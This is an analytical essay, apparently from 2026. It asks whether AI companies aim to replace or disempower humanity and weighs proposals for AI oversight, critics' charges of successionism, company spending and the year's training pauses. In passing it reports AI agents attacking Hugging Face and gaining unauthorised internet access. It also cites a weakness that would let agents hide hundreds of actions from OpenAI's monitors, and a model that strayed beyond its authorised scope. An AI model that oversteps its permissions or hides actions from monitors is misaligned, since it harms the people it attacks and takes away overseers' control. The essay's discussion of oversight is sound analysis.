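Barak makes one of the more concrete proposals. He wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI, and to keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones so that the aligned systems can stop the others from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. According to Zvi, Barak also says that on the current path this will fail and people will quickly lose control. Zvi calls the post excellent but thinks it proves his own point.

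AI may improve faster than people's ability to monitor it. Suppose monitoring can safely handle AI four times as capable as today's, and that this limit doubles every year. If AI's capability doubles every six months, it will reach the limit in two years. To stay in control for longer, people would have to improve monitoring much faster or slow AI to one doubling a year. Barak's plan therefore needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Zvi says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

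Amodei proposes democratic oversight and limits on recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. But The Straits Times notes that he hasn't said how much supervision is enough. Anthropic says in its share-sale filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that each new version speeds up work on the next. People can still nominally supervise such work long after they stop understanding most of it.

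Ball suggested stronger measures in his Harvard lecture. The Harvard Salient, a student publication hostile to the lecture, says he proposed tighter limits on what AI systems can do, restricting information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which he feared would drive dangerous AI underground, as the war on drugs did with drugs. The Salient objects that this would create a monopoly for a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, and pay them for it with taxpayers' money. That is a reasonable objection to the secrecy and incentives, but it applies less to nationalisation, which would take the business away from its owners. None of these measures would keep people in charge if the government came to depend on the AI it had taken over.

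Zvi is right that the main thing missing from these proposals is an explanation of how people would stay in charge, for decades, of systems far more capable than themselves. Building superintelligence without a plan to keep control is reckless, but it is not the same as planning to give control up.

Zvi's preferred alternative, not building superintelligence, would avoid a handover, but it works only if everyone able to build it agrees not to and nobody cheats. Alexander warns that if the most careful companies stopped alone, less careful ones might build it first, and the world would have a worse chance of surviving unless a global pause followed. Zvi replies that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and that resigning from AI companies while raising the alarm clearly works. Even if he is right, public alarm is only the first step towards a treaty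 that governments could verify.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, has made a smaller proposal that doesn't depend on settling this argument. According to Zvi, it wants governments to receive reports on how much of AI development the companies have already automated. These reports would let governments see a company giving its AI more authority while people could still intervene, but they would not stop the company from doing so.

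## Is replacement really a goal of the people building AI?

Some AI companies openly aim to build machines that can do most paid work. None of the leading companies appears to want people to die out, although some of their leaders think AI could kill everyone and are building it anyway. The evidence of intent is much stronger for automating work than for ending humanity, though critics often describe both as part of one project to replace humanity.

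### What the critics argue

Torres makes the broadest charge and thinks the word "successionism" covers too few people. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a worldview they see behind much of the AI industry. The Nation's *Silicon Valley’s Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* lists its parts as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

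Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Extropians were an early transhumanist group. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself faster and faster, and cosmists hope intelligence will spread through space. The rationalists here are an online community devoted to reasoning better. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

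Torres argues that most people who share this worldview, including many who reject successionism, want digital posthumans to replace our species. By this standard, Altman is a "pro-extinctionist", and so is Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that AI will kill everyone. Torres also includes Amodei, who has written that software copies of human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", but concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out.

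*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) cites Jaron Lanier, who told Vox that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe people out, and that some consider it unethical to have children. Lanier works in the industry, so his account deserves some weight. But he didn't name these people, and he told the Wall Street Journal that only a small number want AI to succeed humanity.

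Lovely makes a narrower charge in Obsolete. He calls the pursuit of AGI the "Obsoleting Project" because its aim is a machine that makes human labour unnecessary. He quotes Amodei's description of AI as "a general labor substitute for humans" and objects that nobody voted for such a thing. The charge doesn't require anyone to dislike people, since a company could build the machine out of kindness and still impose it on everyone else.

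In TIME's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026), Liz Bucar, a scholar of religion at Northeastern University, calls the industry's beliefs an eschatology, the theological term for a doctrine about humanity's final destiny. She argues that what people believe is coming affects what they feel obliged to do now. Someone who thinks the world is heading for a paradise run by superintelligence may feel a duty to hurry it along.

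Jeremy Nixon, who founded an AI community called AGI House, has compared AI to the Second Coming, according to La Nación's *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis*. But religious language can mislead. The Free Press' *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* describes a running joke among AI researchers that they are "building God". The writer has never heard anyone mean it literally. Researchers use the phrase to convey how powerful they expect AI to become.

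Bucar is probably right that beliefs about the future shape what people do, but the same belief can lead them in opposite directions. Yudkowsky and Faggella both expect AI to become far more capable than people, but Yudkowsky wants to ban superintelligence, while Faggella wants to build one worthy of taking over. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres distinguishes claims about what will happen from claims about what ought to happen. Showing that AI leaders expect a digital future establishes only that they make the first kind of claim.

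The charge also comes from the political right. Mother Jones' *Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI* (2026) reports that at a conservative conference in 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller told a Palantir executive that people in the AI industry "explicitly want mass unemployment". Amodei has predicted heavy job losses, but as a warning. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he has since suggested slowing or pausing some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt.

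### What can people say in reply?

Many of the people Torres groups together are bitter opponents. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI development, while Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up and lists "existential risk" among the ideas he thinks have demoralised society. Torres would answer that they disagree about how to reach a posthuman future, not whether to have one. That may be true of some of them. The acronym is useful for tracing where their ideas came from, but much less useful for finding out what a particular person is trying to do.

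Wanting people to be free to change their bodies is also different from wanting everyone else to disappear. A woman who takes a drug to live to 150 isn't trying to kill the neighbours who refuse it. Even if Torres is right that enhanced and ordinary humans couldn't coexist for long, people who don't believe this can sincerely want enhancement and also want ordinary humans to survive.

Uploading minds is a harder case. Torres cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who thinks that uploading your mind would be a very expensive form of suicide. If he is right, no one would survive if everyone uploaded. Yet a person who expects to wake up inside the computer doesn't intend to die.

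The charge can also depend on how someone reads a single passage. In his letter to Pinker, Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". One reader on X took this to mean that he wanted AI to disempower people, and Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, took him to be a pro-extinctionist. In the passage, Alexander rejects only a permanent ban and asks that scientists have the time they need to solve alignment.

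Many AI leaders also warn about the disaster that critics accuse them of seeking. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. O'Connell's *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) reports that he put the chance at about 10% and that Amodei publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that some critics suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from competitors.

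Hype doesn't explain the older warnings well. Altman wrote in February 2015, before he had an AI company to promote, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stood to gain from exaggerating AI's power, but for years they mostly dismissed the danger.

A sincere warning suggests that someone doesn't want the disaster, but also that they know what they are risking. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to 830 million expected deaths.

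### Intending a result and foreseeing it

A dentist who pulls a tooth knows it will hurt but doesn't intend the pain. If an injection prevented it, she would still have done everything she set out to do. A torturer does intend the pain, so he would have failed if his victim felt nothing.

Philosophers often illustrate the difference with two pilots. One bombs a weapons factory, knowing the explosion will kill children in the school next door. The other bombs the school to break the enemy's morale. If someone evacuated the children beforehand, the first pilot would be relieved and still bomb the factory, while the second would have to look for another target. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people adjust their plans to bring about what they intend, but not to bring about side effects.

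This gives a practical way to judge AI companies. No leading company would have to change its plans if people turned out to be safe, but the companies would work hard to fix AI that saved no labour, because saving labour is much of what they sell.

A company that sells AI to do people's jobs intends to make their work cheaper to replace, even if it says that it only sells software and that employers decide whom to dismiss. But it doesn't need those people to be unemployed. Suppose an employer pays an accountant $100,000 a year and a company offers an AI that does the same work for $20,000. If the employer has no extra work to do, it saves money only by dismissing the accountant. If it has five times as many customers waiting, it could keep her and use the AI to serve them.

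The law can treat foresight as intent when someone knows a result is virtually certain. In an English murder trial, a jury can find that someone who blew up a plane for the insurance money intended to kill the passengers, because he knew they were virtually certain to die. Taking a one in ten chance of killing everyone is reckless, but it doesn't count as intent even by this standard, because the deaths are far from certain.

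### What the companies say, spend and do

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This is strong evidence that the company wants machines able to replace most workers. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI wants to put those workers out of work, because people can keep doing a job that a machine does better. The company's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which would be impossible if no people were left.

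Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say they want to build advanced AI that is safe and good for humanity. In July 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that some others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output", while Meta would give everyone a personal superintelligence. He was describing his competitors, so he had a reason to make them sound bad. Mechanize, a much smaller company, openly aims to automate the whole economy.

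Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have together committed more than $1 trillion to developing AGI, according to The Week's *The god in the machine*. That commitment shows more reliably than their mission statements that they are serious about building it. But it doesn't show whether they want to replace humanity, because a company would buy many of the same chips to cure cancer or sell software.

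The companies' other spending is more revealing. Anyone who wanted machines to outlast people would need robots that could run mines and chip factories, and would have little reason to fund research on keeping AI under human control. CBS News reports that Anthropic has about 60 research teams looking for threats, building safeguards and studying AI's effects on the economy. Musk's companies spend heavily on robots, which he hopes will one day build civilisations by themselves. However, robots that can do factory work would be worth a great deal to any investor, whatever their views on humanity's future.

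The best evidence that the companies aren't seeking human extinction or disempowerment is that they would almost certainly still build AI if it caused neither. An AI that cured diseases, earned huge profits and reliably obeyed people would give OpenAI and Anthropic everything they say they want. It would disappoint a committed successionist, because people would still be in charge.

Economic replacement is different, because an AI that could help workers but never do their jobs would fall short of OpenAI's definition of AGI and would probably be worth much less to investors. Newport disagrees about the money, arguing in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* that OpenAI and Anthropic could stop work on their most unpredictable long-running agents with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". He guesses that they continue because their leaders see such agents as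 the best route to a digital deity.

Investors appear to be paying for AI that does far more than today's chatbots, and agents that can work alone for days are an obvious way to provide it. So profit could explain some of the riskiest work, contrary to what Newport's claim about revenue implies. His argument is stronger for agents that build better AI, because a company could keep those agents out of its products.

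OpenAI's charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Whether OpenAI follows through could show how much it wants to win. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Some forecasters now think Anthropic may be that close, but OpenAI is still competing hard. This isn't a clear breach, because OpenAI could argue that Anthropic isn't ahead or doesn't share its values. But it suggests that the promise does little to restrain the race.

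### Calls to slow down, and what followed

In 2026 the companies sometimes gave up speed or sales for safety. Anthropic at first limited access to Claude Mythos to just over 40 organisations, to give them time to strengthen their defences against hacking. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that no regulator forced it to do so.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned training run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But smaller-scale training and testing continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

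OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training restarted on October 1. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

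OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, even a complete halt of that length would delay progress by only about a fifth of a doubling period. The pauses gave OpenAI time to repair its security but hardly changed when more powerful AI would arrive.

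In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

Slowing down together proved harder. Donald Trump rejected the idea for fear of losing ground to China, and four plaintiffs sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), calling a joint slowdown an illegal agreement between competitors. Standart's *Обвиниха четиримата големи в заговор за забавяне на изкуствения интелект* quotes one of their lawyers as arguing that private deals could let AI escape human control and that the government should make the rules. The legal risk gives companies a real reason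 to be careful about coordinating, but they could also use it as an excuse not to coordinate.

By early December there was no public sign of a joint limit on the pace of AI development. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) argues that this trillion-dollar sale and the speed of the technology are hastening the apocalypse the company claims to be preventing. New shareholders will make it more expensive to slow down.

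Anthropic had also weakened one of its safeguards in February, when it dropped a promise to pause development whenever its protections were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands at great sacrifice, but finds other decisions deeply disappointing. He doubts that a leaked AI bill the company had drafted would have been better than passing nothing, because the bill would have overridden so many state laws.

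The pauses are evidence against the idea that OpenAI wants to lose control of AI, since it could have let its escaped agents carry on. They are weaker evidence against successionism in general, because someone like Faggella, who wants a worthy successor, would also stop a badly behaved AI. A company that cared only about lawsuits might have done the same.

### What else could explain the race?

Four ordinary motives could explain why people build something they consider dangerous. Companies would respond differently to a change in circumstances depending on which motive they have.

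| Explanation | What it predicts | How it fits so far |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Companies drop work that won't pay and resist costly rules | Well, though OpenAI held back a model it could have sold |
| Fear that a rival gets there first | They slow down if their rivals must do so too | Well, but nobody has tested it |
| Belief that AI is inevitable | They prepare for AI instead of trying to prevent it | Well for Amodei and Musk |
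| Hope of curing disease | They put medicine first and accept delays that make AI much safer | Partly |
| Wish to replace humanity | They continue without profit or rivals, and oppose lasting human control | Poorly for the leading companies |

Profit explains most of what the companies do now, but not why some of them were founded. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, when AGI looked like a terrible investment. Its founders must have wanted something else as well, whether to protect people from AI, to advance science or to be the ones who built AGI.

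People who are frightened of AI keep working on it because they fear their rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was very urgent to prepare for similar developments outside the company. Anthropic's new pause policy, which makes pausing depend on how far ahead the company is, fits this explanation especially well. A company that wanted to replace humanity would have no reason to set that condition.

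In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Someone who believes this will think that resigning achieves little and that it is better to have careful people in charge. La Nación's columnist doesn't find this argument absurd, but thinks the industry's casual attitude can't be fully explained without its leaders' messianic dreams. Those dreams probably do make the risk feel more worthwhile, but most are about escaping death or living in space, and people can want either without wanting humanity to end.

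Amodei's hopes for medicine appear sincere. His father died of an illness that doctors learned to treat much more successfully a few years later, and Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) credits his parents for his strong sense of responsibility. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists biology and neuroscience first among the fields AI could transform.

Yet the hope of cures is a reason to slow down if doing so makes AI even slightly safer. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, or about 0.7% of everyone alive. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should accept that delay if it would reduce the chance to 9.2%, even if they ignore future generations. Amodei's call to pace the frontier fits this reasoning, but the speed of Anthropic's research doesn't,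 unless he thinks a delay by Anthropic alone would achieve nothing.

These motives can easily coexist, and a person may not know which one matters most. Companies' reactions to a binding global limit on AI would show their main motive better than any interview, since those that mainly feared their rivals should welcome the limit and those that mainly wanted profit might fight it. The wish to replace humanity would be the best explanation only if a company kept trying to build an uncontrollable successor after losing both its rivals and its customers.

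### How strong is the evidence of intent?

There is strong evidence that economic replacement is a goal. OpenAI's charter describes machines that could do most paid work, Mechanize wants to automate all of it, and the leading companies sell agents that take on longer and longer jobs. It is less clear whether they want people to stop working. Amodei, at least, presents mass unemployment as something to soften or delay.

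The evidence that transformation is a goal is moderately strong, but it concerns individuals more than companies. Altman, Musk and Thiel have spoken in favour of radically changing human beings, and Altman and Musk have founded companies to connect brains to computers. There is little evidence that they want to force this on anyone, or that AI companies are building AGI mainly for this purpose.

The evidence that AI developers intend to disempower humanity is weak, but there is strong evidence that they are being reckless about the risk. Some people in the industry expect or even favour a handover to AI, but Amodei and Altman reject it, and no leading company has adopted it as a goal. Yet the companies are racing to build systems they don't know how to control, while asking governments to make them slow down.

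There is no good evidence that any leading AI company intends human extinction. Some successionists and AI workers may accept or even welcome it, but the most anyone has shown about the heads of these companies is that some think it could happen and have decided to take the risk.
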